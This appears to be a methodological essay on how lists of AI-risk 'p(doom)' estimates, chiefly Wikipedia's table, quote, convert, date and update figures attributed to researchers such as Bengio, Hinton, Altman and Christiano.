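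A list can refer readers to another list without making its sourcing circular, as long as it doesn't use the referral in place of evidence. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for more references, but gives its own citation for each person on the chart.

Changing the reference won't fix a circular chain of citations. A Wikipedia editor who replaced the TechRadar article with PauseAI's list would be more open about where LeCun's figure probably came from, but would still have no statement by LeCun.

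## Turning what someone said into a figure

Even when a tracer finds the person's words, the words often don't fit the figure column. People say "around" or "maybe", agree with a number the interviewer suggested, give different answers to two versions of the question, or make a joke. Somebody then has to code the answer, or decide what to enter in the cell. The same sentence can produce very different entries under different keepers' coding rules.

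Few keepers of these lists state a rule for turning what someone said into a figure. Leiss and Smith say on their chart at Simon Fraser University that they show a range where the person gave one, and they advise caution in comparing figures. Globaia accepts only numbers that the person stated. Wikipedia's article has no such rule, so each row depends on the judgement of whoever last edited it.

### What can go in the cell

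A single number is right when the person gave one, though the coder may have to convert it. In November 2023 Vitalik Buterin posted that his p(doom) was "around 0.1". Wikipedia's editors correctly entered this as about 10%, but a hurried coder could have entered 0.1%.

Dario Amodei's latest answer was also a single number. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when an interviewer asked him on stage for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Wikipedia cites this article for an entry of 10–25%, but the 10 predates it. In the summer of 2025, Wikipedia's editors cited the New York Times and a 2023 post by Liron Shapira for the range. By March 2026 they had replaced both references with the Axios article but kept the range. A better entry would be 25%, dated September 2025, with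 10–25% beside it as an earlier figure.

When someone gave a range, the list should show that range, because narrowing it makes them sound more certain than they were. But people give ranges for different reasons. According to a footnote in Wikipedia's table, Scott Aaronson's 5–50% depends on the definition of doom, so he may have a fairly exact number in mind for each definition. Jan Leike accepted 10–90% as a rough statement of how little he knew. Replacing his range with its midpoint would hide that uncertainty and put him at 50%, the same as Emad Mostaque, who called the outcome a coin toss.

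Some people give only a limit. If Anyone Builds It quotes Dan Hendrycks as writing that his p(doom) was "> 80%". The "greater than" sign is his own, so a list should keep it. An inequality is informative when it limits the person's estimate to a narrow range at one end of the scale. Wikipedia's entry of ">0%" for both Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives readers almost no information, because it is compatible with both Yann LeCun's entry of under 0.01% and Eliezer Yudkowsky's of over 95%.

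Two figures belong in one cell only if the person answered two different questions. Each figure needs a label for its question, or readers will take the two figures for the ends of a range.

The remaining choice is to quote the person and enter no figure. Readers can't sort or average quotations, which is a real drawback for some of them, but it also keeps them from calculating with a number the person never gave.

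All of these choices have caused problems in Wikipedia's table. The entries below come from stored copies of the article, so a change from one column to the next may have happened at any time between the two copies.

| Person | May 2025 | June 2025 | August 2025 | March 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Sam Altman | Not listed | >50% | Not listed | >0% | >0% |
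| Roko Mijic | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | −60% to −50% | Not listed |
| Holden Karnofsky | Not listed | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10–90% |
| Richard Sutton | Not listed | 0% | 0%, with a note | Not listed | Not listed |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to >50% | >50% | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | 10–20% and >50%, labelled | 10–20% and >50%, labelled |

Most of the changes came from somebody reading the same statement differently or finding another that was already public, rather than from the person saying anything new.

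### Bengio's inputs

In July 2023 Yoshua Bengio told Australia's ABC News, "I got around, like, 20 per cent probability that it turns out catastrophic." This is easy to code because he gave the figure himself and it is a single number. A list can show "around" as "c." or in a footnote.

Wikipedia listed 20% in November 2024 and still did in May 2025. By June the entry was 50%, and it stayed there until at least March 2026. By December 2026 it was 20% again. The editors cited the same ABC News article throughout.

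The 50% almost certainly came from the footnote. ABC News had explained that Bengio arrived at his figure from several inputs, including a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level abilities within a decade and a more than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity on a large scale. In the May 2025 version of *P(doom)*, the footnote quoted these two inputs but not Bengio's answer. Anyone who checked the entry against the footnote could have concluded in good faith that the 20% was a mistake. The June 2025 version changed the figure but kept the footnote word for word.

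Multiplying the two inputs shows why neither can be the result. One is 50% and the other is above 50%, so their product is above 25%. Bengio's answer was 20%, so he must have rounded down or included something else, such as the chance that people stop the attack. If he multiplied, the product of the remaining inputs was less than 0.8, because 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

An answer of 50% would hardly fit the inputs. If a catastrophe within the decade requires human-level AI, and such AI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, the chance of catastrophe can reach 50% only if catastrophe is certain to follow. Bengio put the chance of it following at "greater than 50 per cent", which is far from certain. A coder who did this calculation would have gone back to the article.

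A reader comparing the copies from May and June 2025 could have thought that Bengio had become far more worried within weeks. A better coding is "c. 20%, July 2023, 'turns out catastrophic'", with a footnote that gives the inputs and labels them as inputs. The December 2026 version is close to this. Its footnote begins with Bengio's sentence and then gives the inputs, so an editor who reads the first line can tell the two apart.

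### Two jokes

Sam Altman made his best-known remark about the end of the world in 2015, before OpenAI existed, when he was running the start-up investor Y Combinator. An Airbnb executive was interviewing him on stage at a company conference. AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", Altman told the audience, "but in the meantime, there'll be great companies." Weinberger (2015), in *The head of Silicon Valley's most important startup farm*, reported the remark among Altman's "most choice thoughts" of the day.

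The remark is phrased as a joke that treats the end of the world as a drawback to an otherwise good investment, but it had something serious behind it. In the same interview, Altman said that if he were President Obama he might commit $100 billion to AI safety research, and that he had just invested in a company doing such research. Galef (2015), in *Sam Altman Investing in ‘AI Safety Research’*, quoted the whole sentence on the Future of Life Institute's website on 6 June 2015 and took it as a sign of real concern. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman, the man behind ChatGPT, is increasingly alarmed*, called it "at least partially in jest", which seems about right.

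In June 2025 Wikipedia listed Altman at over 50%, citing a June 2016 CNN story about OpenAI's plan for a household robot. CNN had quoted him as saying that AI will "...most likely lead to the end of the world", but left out the second half of the remark, about great companies. It said he had made the remark at a tech forum "last fall". Weinberger's report is from June 2015, so CNN either had the wrong season or was reporting a later occasion when he said the same thing. Business Insider's *Elon Musk's $1 billion nonprofit wants to build a robot* covered the same plan and included the second half, so an editor who used that article would have seen that he was joking.

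The coding rule was sensible, since "most likely" means a probability above 50%, which is correctly recorded as an inequality. But the editor had already made the mistake of treating the sentence as a forecast. The shortened version still misleads people. Tom's Guide's *I think AI will probably lead to the end of the world* complains that the quotation keeps circulating without its ending, and argues that it "wasn't a forecast". The article quotes slightly different wording ("probably, most likely, sort of"), and the extra "sort of" makes the remark even harder to read literally.

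The editors had removed Altman by August 2025, but by March 2026 he was listed again at over 0%, with a reference to MD MEETS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, an October 2025 interview by Mathias Döpfner, the head of the publisher Axel Springer. The difference between the June 2025 and March 2026 entries doesn't show that Altman had become less worried, because the first was based on a joke and the second on an answer with no usable number. The December 2026 version has a footnote, "Big enough to take seriously", which is far more informative than ">0%". The reference links to a point 24 minutes and 58 seconds into the video, so readers can check whether those are Altman's exact words. If they are, they should be the entry. The 2015 remark can go in a note, quoted whole, dated June 2015 and marked as a joke.

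On 10 January 2026, Roko Mijic, known for a thought experiment about a vengeful future AI, posted, "My P(doom) is negative 50%". The March 2026 version of *P(doom)* lists him at −60% to −50% and also cites a March 2025 post announcing his appearance on Shapira's podcast. The −60% presumably comes from the podcast, in which case the editors combined two remarks made ten months apart into a range.

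A probability can't be negative, so Mijic can't have meant −50% as a p(doom) in the ordinary sense. He may have meant that AI makes the world safer, with −50% being the chance of catastrophe with AI minus the chance without it. In that case, the chance without AI must be at least 50%, and his p(doom) could be anything from 0 to 50%. Readers therefore couldn't tell from the range in the table how dangerous Mijic thinks AI is, and anyone averaging the column would have pulled the result down with an impossible value. It would be better to list no figure and instead quote his sentence with its date.

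A joke can sometimes be turned into a figure. The software engineer Grady Booch compared his p(doom) to the probability of all the oxygen in his room moving to a corner and suffocating him. Physics doesn't strictly forbid this, but it is so unlikely that Wikipedia's "c. 0%" is a fair translation. Booch's joke can be translated because it is about how likely a catastrophe is, whereas Altman's depends on not caring how likely it is.

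### Karnofsky's view of other people

Wikipedia's table listed Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, at 50% from June 2025 until at least March 2026, citing only an article in The Spectator. By December 2026 it listed him at 10–90%, citing a post he wrote in August 2022. The editors accessed the post on 6 October 2026, so they probably changed the entry around then.

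They were right to prefer Karnofsky's own writing to a magazine, and the problem is easy to see because they quoted the relevant passage in a footnote. Karnofsky was discussing a "nearcast", his word for a forecast that assumes powerful AI will arrive soon, in a world much like today's. He wrote that he didn't have "much sympathy" for anyone highly confident that AI would or wouldn't take over in that case. In brackets, he defined highly confident as giving odds under 10% or over 90%.

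The two numbers are the points beyond which he thinks other people are overconfident. If he applied that standard to himself, we can infer that his own estimate was somewhere between them, but he could have had 25% in mind, or 60%, or no figure at all. Leike's entry in the same table is also 10–90%, but Leike accepted the range as his own, so the two identical entries record different kinds of statement.

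In a single sentence in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that "AI doom is 70% likely" and that people who put it below about 20% were being very unreasonable. If only the second half of that sentence had been preserved, a coder using the method behind Karnofsky's entry would have listed Kokotajlo at "20% or more", a minimum 50 points below his actual estimate.

The figure column also omits that Karnofsky's odds are conditional on powerful AI arriving soon and that they refer to an AI takeover, which is narrower than some definitions of doom. A better entry would leave the figure blank and add a note: "In 2022, thought odds of AI takeover below 10% or above 90% were overconfident, assuming powerful AI arrives soon."

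The old 50% is the midpoint of 10% and 90%. The Spectator may have calculated it from the same post, or Karnofsky may have given the number somewhere else. The figure should be marked "not traced" until someone finds where he said it.

### Sutton's zero

In June 2025, *P(doom)* listed Richard Sutton at 0%, directly below Marc Andreessen, who was also at 0%. Readers would naturally have concluded that both men thought an AI catastrophe was impossible. The source cited for Sutton was a video of a talk he gave in Singapore. By August, the editors had added a footnote saying that Sutton rejects the possibility of such a catastrophe because he "does not consider human extinction as necessarily bad".

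The 0% is therefore a judgement about value. A person's p(doom) depends on how likely they think various outcomes are and which of those outcomes they count as doom. Most people agree that human extinction counts, so the second step goes unnoticed. Joseph Carlsmith's calculation is unusual in giving that step a separate factor, the final 95%. His other five factors multiply to about 5.4%. If he replaced the 95% with 0, his p(doom) would be 0, but he would still think humanity had a 5.4% chance of permanently losing power.

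Sutton's 0% would be the same whether he thought human extinction very unlikely or quite likely, so it isn't evidence about how safe AI is. A list would do better to record "no figure for extinction" and note that he doesn't regard extinction as necessarily bad.

The editors removed the row before March 2026. This got rid of a misleading zero, but it also removed an uncommon opinion held by one of the most distinguished researchers in the field. A list of quotations can easily include such an opinion. If the table had kept his row with his view in words instead of a number, readers would have learned that the disagreement over AI is partly about what would count as a disaster.

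### Hinton's two figures

Geoffrey Hinton gave his two figures in a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. His own view was more than 50%, and he gave 10–20% after allowing for his colleagues' opinions.

People who work with explicit probabilities have terms for the distinction he was making. An *independent impression* is what someone believes from the arguments and evidence they have weighed themselves, without giving weight to the fact that others disagree. An *all-things-considered belief* also takes that disagreement into account. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the idea to a comment by Rolf Nelson on the blog Overcoming Bias, regretting the lack of an accepted term for each person's opinion "before they factored in the opinions of the others". Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" in the discussion that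 followed.

A made-up calculation shows how far the second step can move a figure. Suppose Hinton's own impression is 50% and he takes his colleagues' view to be 5%, the median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. To end up at 15%, he would have to weight his own view at two-ninths and theirs at seven-ninths, since 2/9 × 50 + 7/9 × 5 = 15. He probably did nothing so formal, but the gap between his figures suggests that he gives a lot of weight to people who disagree with him, which neither figure would show alone.

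Both figures are legitimate, but they have different uses. If Hinton had to bet or advise a government, he would presumably use 10–20%. Independent impressions are more useful for pooling the judgement of many experts. Suppose three experts have independent impressions of 60%, 20% and 10%. If each learns the others' views and moves all the way to the average, a list will show 30% three times. The experts will seem to agree closely, even though their own impressions differed by a factor of six before they deferred to each other.

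The boundary between an impression and a belief is not sharp. The economist Robin Hanson pointed out in 2009 that there are many degrees of indirectness, and asked whether something he had looked up in an encyclopedia would be part of his impression or only of his belief. Hinton's impression must also rest partly on other people's experiments, but he sets aside their conclusions about the risk.

Wikipedia's editors coded Hinton's answer in three different ways. In May 2025 the entry was "10% to >50%", which looks like one very vague opinion. Its footnote gave a condition (no strong regulation) and a period of 30 years, which seem to apply only to an older 10% estimate from the New York Times. In June the entry was just ">50%", the figure Hinton had said he didn't usually give. By August it had both figures, labelled "all-things-considered" and "independent impression". The labels are the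 editors' own, but they fit what he said, and this is the best coded of the difficult entries in the table.

News reports tend to give only Hinton's lower figure. Axios's September 2026 guide to p(doom) listed him at 10–20% and didn't mention the higher figure. Reports also differ on what the lower figure means. CBS News described it as the risk that AI will eventually take control from humans. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese account of his October 2026 interview with the Guardian, described it as the chance that AI causes human extinction in the next few decades. A full entry for Hinton therefore needs both figures, a label for each and, for each statement, the event as he described it.

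### Whether to code at all

Readers come to a list for numbers, so empty cells will disappoint them. The community that coined "p(doom)" tends to state beliefs as percentages, so a table restricted to people who do so overrepresents that community. Coding "most likely" as over 50% allows the list to include people who would never volunteer a percentage. One might also argue that a rough conversion does little harm when the figures are already so rough. Hinton told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess", as Axios reported.

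Hinton's other remarks that autumn partly support the loose approach. On the BBC's Newsnight in September 2026, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. He added that nobody knew how to make a proper estimate, and that it would be silly to say 1%. A strict coder would hesitate to enter even the 10%, because Hinton was responding to Jacob Coxon's claim that there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. A loose coder would enter "c. 10%" and be roughly right about how worried Hinton is.

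The same month, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, called predictions of doom "hurtful", as Scribner (2026) reported in *Enough predictions*, and objected that Hinton's number was based on neither science nor research. Hinton answered him in the Guardian interview, at about the time he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He said he wasn't predicting anything, but wanted to get across that something extremely serious could really happen. People wouldn't get into a car if they were told it had a 10% chance of rolling over, he said, and he used the number to make the risk feel that serious.

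Huang attacked the number as a forecast, but Hinton was defending it as a warning. If a figure that the speaker chose himself can be misread this badly, one that an editor made up from a joke will fare worse. Loose coding also puts an editor's estimate under someone else's name. The ">50%" next to Altman's name was an anonymous editor's estimate of what Altman had meant, and nothing in the row indicated that.

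I think the deciding consideration, at least for people who keep these lists, is that loose coding can't be undone. Readers who have the original words can convert them into a rough number, even one that differs from the editor's, but they can't recover the remark about "great companies" from ">50%" alone.

A list that refuses to convert words into figures loses less than you might expect. In Wikipedia's December 2026 table, this would clearly remove the figures for Altman and Karnofsky, and probably the one for Hassabis, whose ">0%" has the footnote "Worth researching really carefully". Nearly everyone else would keep a number. Those three would have a sentence instead, which in each case is more informative than the figure. A keeper who still wants a number for everyone can put rough conversions in a separate column under the keeper's own name, so that nobody quotes them as the speaker's.

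Only the person who gave an answer can turn it into a figure with full authority. After a dispute with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote them out in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* so that he could refer people to one page. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives a 25% chance that it arrives by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. These are estimates of when AI will reach that level, not of doom, but each gives an event, a date and a number in his own words, so someone keeping a list would only have to copy them.

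## Dating an entry and telling when it is stale

An accurately copied figure is still only the person's opinion on one day, and people can change their minds about AI quickly. According to a footnote in Wikipedia's table, Dan Hendrycks's figure of over 80% was up from about 20% two years earlier, so a list that still had his old figure would have been off by about 60 points. Readers need to know how old a figure is and whether the person has said anything since.

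### Four dates for one figure

The *statement date* is the day the person said or wrote the words. The *report date* is the day somebody else published them. The *lookup date* is the day an editor opened the source, and the *check date* is the day somebody last searched for anything newer.

The references for Paul Christiano's row in Wikipedia's December 2026 table show how far apart these dates can be. Christiano posted his estimates on 27 April 2023, and The Independent reported a 50% chance of "doom" on 3 May. Editors opened that article on 19 June 2024 and Christiano's post on 7 October 2026. The October date is the closest the row has to a check date. The date column gives the report date, 3 May 2023.

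Readers need the statement date to work out what the person could have known. A figure from April 2023, for example, was given when GPT-4 had been out for only a few weeks. The report date is the latest the remark could have been made, but the remark may be years older. The lookup date helps readers find a stored copy if the link dies, but has nothing to do with the person's opinion.

The date of a statement can also determine the period a forecast covers. AI Impacts describes Toby Ord's 10% as the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2120, because he was writing in 2020 about the next hundred years. Counting from the 2023 date in Wikipedia's table would give 2123. A three-year error matters little over a century, but it would move a one-year forecast to a period the speaker never discussed.

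A statement made on a podcast dates from the day of recording, which listeners often can't find out. The publication date is a reasonable substitute if the entry labels it as one.

### What Wikipedia's date column contains

The heading of the column is just "Date", and the editors have filled it with at least three of the four.

| Person | Date in the column | What happened that day | Better date |
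|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger | 8 September 2026 | He apparently made the statement (the cited CNBC article is from the next day) | No change |
| Shane Legg | 23 May 2025 | An editor looked up the interview | 17 May 2011, according to the reference |
| Marc Andreessen | 19 June 2024 | An editor looked up the article | 11 March 2024 or earlier |
| Benjamin Mann | 22 July 2025 | An editor looked up the video | 20 July 2025 |
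| Toby Ord | 8 October 2023 | ABC News published the cited article | 2020 |
| Paul Christiano | 3 May 2023 | The Independent published the cited article | 27 April 2023 |
| Jan Leike | 12 July 2023 | Nothing relevant; someone probably misread a date | Day of his podcast interview |

Legg's entry has by far the worst error. According to LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI*, Alexander Kruel started asking people about the risks of AI in 2011, and Legg was among those who answered. Kruel asked how likely "badly done AI" was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that it depended on the definition, since extinction within a year of something like human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For the one-year case he wrote, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%. I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

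Wikipedia lists Legg's p(doom) as "c. 5–50%", an estimate he gave in 2011, before Google owned DeepMind, and on the condition that people build the AI badly. The row gives a date in 2025 and describes him as a co-founder and the chief AGI scientist of Google DeepMind, so it looks like a recent estimate by a senior figure at one of the leading laboratories. A LessWrong user later asked him for a follow-up to learn whether his opinion had changed, but Legg replied that they weren't doing any media at the time. He may still think the same.

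The Andreessen entry makes the same mistake, but its date is only about three months off, because an editor happened to open the New Yorker article soon after it came out. The date for Mann is two days off. The error from entering a lookup date is therefore small for new sources but can be very large for old ones.

Leike's date has a different explanation. The rows for Leike, Hendrycks and Grady Booch all cite the Fast Company article on p(doom), but Leike's has the date 12 July 2023 and the other two have 7 December 2023. December is almost certainly right, because a news aggregator's summary of the article is dated 7 December, the same week as the other early press articles on p(doom). Americans write 7 December as 12/7, which most Europeans would read as 12 July. The reference at the foot of Wikipedia's article has the July date, so an editor probably misread the date there first and somebody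 then copied it into Leike's row. Neither date is when Leike gave his range, which comes from his interview with 80,000 Hours.

Phrases like "last week" can also mislead anyone working out a date. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, writes that Hubinger posted his figure "a couple of weeks ago". The page is dated 22 October, which would put the post in early October, a month too late. But the page's metadata shows it was last changed on 23 September, and two weeks before that is about right. Harford evidently wrote the column in September and published it on his site a month later. TechRadar's "earlier this month" for Elon Musk's remark at the Abundance Summit is misleading in a similar way.

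### How old the figures are

Nine of the 39 entries have no date: those of Lina Khan, David Krueger, William MacAskill, Musk, Casey Newton, Kevin Roose, Emmett Shear, Roman Yampolskiy and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The median date of the other 30 is 1 March 2025, 21 months before the version of 5 December 2026. That is halfway between the dates of the two middle entries, Nate Silver's (27 January 2025) and Daniel Kokotajlo's (3 April 2025).

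Moving Legg to 2011 puts him first in the order and moves everyone who had been ahead of him one place later. The middle two are now Emad Mostaque (4 December 2024) and Silver, and the median becomes 31 December 2024. A fourteen-year error therefore changes the median by only two months. It changes the mean by nearly six months, and the age of the oldest entry from about four years to fifteen and a half. Correcting the other dates in the table above doesn't change the median, because none of those entries crosses the middle.

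The blank cells matter more. Five of the nine people without dates (Khan, Newton, Roose, Shear and Yudkowsky) have entries that rest on the Fast Company or New York Times articles of December 2023, so they had given their figures by then. Musk's remark is from March 2024, and Yampolskiy's two figures are from March and June 2024. Adding these seven gives 37 dated entries, and the median falls to 27 June 2024, the date of Geoffrey Hinton's entry. The other two, Krueger and MacAskill, spoke on podcasts. Whatever the dates of those episodes, the median for all 39 entries must fall between 7 April and 15 November 2024.

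Half of the figures in the table are more than two years old, and Hendrycks's figure quadrupled in two years. The first count of 21 months was too low mainly because the undated entries are mostly old. Even the corrected ages are minimums, since several of the dates are still report dates.

### Old or stale

An entry is stale if the person has since said something that changes or replaces it, not simply because it is old. Some people instead confirm their earlier figure. On 9 September 2026 the developer known as 15 posted "<1%" and added that the figure "hasn't changed much". Legg used to do the same with his prediction for the arrival of human-level AI, and at the end of 2011 he announced that he would once again leave it unchanged. A list can give a confirmed figure the date of the confirmation, with the original date beside it.

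Only a later statement by the same person proves that an entry is stale. Finding one means searching for the person's name with words like "chance", "risk" and "takeover", limited to the time since the statement date. Searching only for "p(doom)" would miss many people who dislike the term or don't know it. If nothing turns up, the searcher should still record the date of the search as the check date.

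Two quicker checks are whether the person's job label is out of date and whether the page was edited recently. They can show where to search first, but PauseAI's list shows why neither is enough. The May 2026 copy calls Khan "head of FTC", the US competition regulator, and lists Yann LeCun as working at Meta, though by then Khan had been out of office for over a year and LeCun had left Meta.

Both labels were right in the copy from about November 2024. Between the two copies, PauseAI added Mostaque, Silver and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn. The page had therefore been edited recently, but the labels suggest that nobody had reread Khan's and LeCun's rows. An edit to a page is weak evidence that anyone has checked a particular entry. The note on Hinton has the same problem, since PauseAI had left the phrase "recently said" in it for about a year and a half.

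The labels don't prove that the figures are wrong. Khan may still think what she thought in 2023, since losing a government post is no reason to change one's mind about AI. LeCun made a later statement in September 2026, a comparison with a nuclear holocaust, but he gave no number and PauseAI's copy predates it. A correct label is even weaker evidence about a figure, as Legg's entry shows.

AI Impacts last changed its page on 1 December 2023, so a reader can see straight away that it fails the editing test. At least three of the 15 people on it have since given figures newer than the ones it shows, or had already done so. The page lists Andrew Critch at 80% for 2023, while Wikipedia's table has him at 85% in November 2024. Scott Aaronson's 2% is marked "Yes" under "Most Recent?", but he gave another answer in October 2026. Christiano's 2019 figure is also marked "Yes", but he published a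 newer one in April 2023, seven months before AI Impacts last changed the page, so that "Yes" was out of date from the start.

### Replacing, appending and flagging

What to do with a later statement depends on whether it answers the same question.

- **Replace** the figure if the person has given a new one, in their own words, for the same event, period and conditions. The old figure should stay in a note with its date, because the change is worth knowing about.
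- **Append** the new figure if the event, the period or a condition is different. The old answer may still be the person's latest on its own question.
- **Flag** the entry if the later statement suggests a change but has no number, or if the new number is only available second-hand. A flag also suits an entry whose label is out of date and which nobody has checked.

Most later statements fall under the second or third rule, because interviewers rarely repeat the exact wording of a question asked three years earlier.

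### Christiano's two fifties

Christiano's 50% in Wikipedia's table is rounded from his 2023 estimate of a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* breaks that figure down. An AI takeover accounts for 22 points, including 7 for a takeover by still smarter systems that the first ones build. Most humans dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, adds 9. The remaining 15 must be for ways of ruining the future without a takeover or most humans dying. His 20% for most humans dying combines the same 9 points with 11 for deaths in a takeover, so he thought that about half of takeovers would kill most people.

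In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026) quotes a statement in which he wrote of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". He gave no number, so the right response at that point was to flag his entry as possibly stale. Wikipedia's editors consulted his 2023 post a month later and added a good footnote, but the row doesn't show that he had said anything since.

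In November, in his opening Hinton Lecture in Toronto, Christiano said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He defined a takeover as AI systems being in control on Earth, with people as powerless to stop them as an ordinary person would be against the US military. A week later, Patel (2026) published a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano*, in which Christiano gave figures for the next year alone.

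| Statement | Event | Period | Condition | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Future irreversibly messed up | Ten years from powerful AI | None stated | 46% |
| April 2023 | AI takeover | Open-ended | None stated | 22% |
| Lecture, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | Development as fast as possible | "something like a coin flip" |
| Podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
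| Podcast, November 2026 | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow it much | "significantly more than a 10% risk" |

*On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) opens with the summary that pressing ahead as fast as possible gives a 50% chance of things ending disastrously. This keeps the condition but leaves out the three years and replaces "takeover" with a vaguer outcome. An editor in a hurry could easily conclude from it that Christiano hasn't changed his mind. Anyone who coded that sentence would enter 50% in a row that already has 50%, and update only the date.

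His figures for takeover are the most sensible ones to compare. In 2023 he gave 22% with no deadline. In 2026 he gave roughly 10% for the next twelve months alone, which is nearly half the risk he had earlier seen in the entire future. The coin flip is harder to compare because it assumes that nobody slows down, a condition he didn't attach in 2023. Even so, he is clearly much more worried, mostly about how soon takeover could happen.

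The press coverage was surprisingly careful. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) explains that the two figures cover different periods and that the larger one is conditional, but it describes the condition as laboratories failing to take "proactive steps", which is vaguer than developing AI as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, dated 17 November, gives the podcast's publication date as 16 November, so readers can use that date instead of the report's. The day of the lecture is less clear. Gibbs puts it on Tuesday, while Wells puts the first lecture on Monday night, under a subtitle that refers to Tuesday. A recording would settle this, but "November 2026" is precise enough.

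The November figures belong beside the 50% because they concern a different event, period and set of conditions. If a list has room for only one figure, I would choose the 10%, because it is recent, in his own words and about a definite event. The period it covers also ends in November 2027, after which it can be compared with what happened but is no longer an estimate of the future.

### Aaronson's two questions

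Aaronson's figure was 2% in 2023 and 5–50% in October 2026, but the questions were different, so the increase may not reflect a change in his view. The 2% figure also has an odd history.

Aaronson wrote that he might accept up to a 0.02 probability of existential catastrophe in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers took this for his estimate of the risk from AI, and Zvi Mowshowitz asked him why it was "merely" 2%. He replied in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that he had never given that estimate, and that his answer "crucially depends on how you phrase the question". He then gave around 2% as his answer to one version of the question, which asked whether the generative AI race, which he dated from the founding of OpenAI, would play a central causal role in human extinction.

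In the same post he said the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century from any cause, including nuclear war and climate change, was far higher than 2%. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any such catastrophe, because it would soon be part of everything people do, but he didn't expect it to be the only cause worth discussing.

According to the footnote to his 2026 entry, he counts "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" in which AI plays a "causal role". That is close to the broader question from 2023, but it drops the word "central" and isn't restricted to extinction. If he had been asked the 2026 question in 2023, his answer would have been well above 2% then too, so much of the apparent rise comes from the change of question.

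Some of the rise is probably real. Between the dates of the two figures, Aaronson wrote in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his piece on Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, that the two men had been more far-sighted than he was and that "the least I can do is update," but he gave no number. The footnote doesn't establish that the 5% in the new range is his answer for the narrowest definition, which would make the rise from 2% to 5%. Someone would have to listen to the interview or ask him to find out.

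Wikipedia's table never included the 2%, so its editors can reasonably list only the recent range. AI Impacts should add that range as a new row and keep the old one, which has nearly the full wording of the 2023 question. The "Yes" beside the 2% is now wrong if it means his latest public estimate, but the 2% may still be his latest answer to that question.

### Amodei's range

Dario Amodei's row is the simplest of the three. It still has his range from 2023, although he gave 25% in September 2025. Neither figure comes with an exact event or a deadline, so no clear difference between the questions justifies keeping both as current, and the 25% should replace the range.

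The date column makes the old range look current. Its date, 17 September 2025, applies only to the upper end, and the lower end is at least 21 months older.

At least one reader took the range as current. In September 2026, the programmer Armin Ronacher looked up the Wikipedia article and wrote in his blog post *P(doom)* that Amodei's "apparent probability of something bad happening seems to be between 10-25%". He hedged with "apparent" and "seems", but nothing in the row showed that the 10 was out of date.

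PauseAI had probably not adopted Amodei's new figure of 25% either. The May 2026 copy of its list is sorted from highest to lowest and has Amodei below Yoshua Bengio, whose figure is 20%. At 25%, Amodei would be above Bengio.

The 25% may now need a flag too. The same week, Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace at the frontier of AI. According to Ronacher, he describes a scenario of persistent botnets (networks of hijacked computers that are hard to shut down). Somebody should check the essay for a new estimate. Until then, the entry should note that he wrote about the risk again a year after giving the figure.

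## Auditing a whole table

Most of the entries discussed so far came up because something about them was odd, such as a joke coded as a forecast or a date fourteen years too late, so they are a poor guide to the rest of Wikipedia's table. Finding out how often its entries are poorly supported requires asking the same questions about all 39 in the version of 5 December 2026.

### What the 39 entries cite

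The auditor opens each entry's reference and sorts the entry by the kind of source found there: a recording or its transcript, a press report, a social media post, or a longer piece by the person. If an entry cites two kinds of source, the auditor uses the one closer to the person's own words.

| What the editors cite | Entries | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| Recording or transcript | 15 | Aaronson, Altman, Buterin, Critch, Destiny, Duvenaud, Fridman, Hassabis, Hinton, Kokotajlo, Krueger, Leahy, MacAskill, Mann, Mowshowitz |
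| Press report | 15 | Amodei, Andreessen, Bengio, Booch, Hendrycks, Hubinger, Khan, LeCun, Leike, Musk, Newton, Ord, Roose, Shear, Yudkowsky |
| Social media post | 5 | 15, Irving, Mostaque, Tegmark, Yampolskiy |
| The person's own longer writing | 4 | Christiano, Karnofsky, Legg, Silver |

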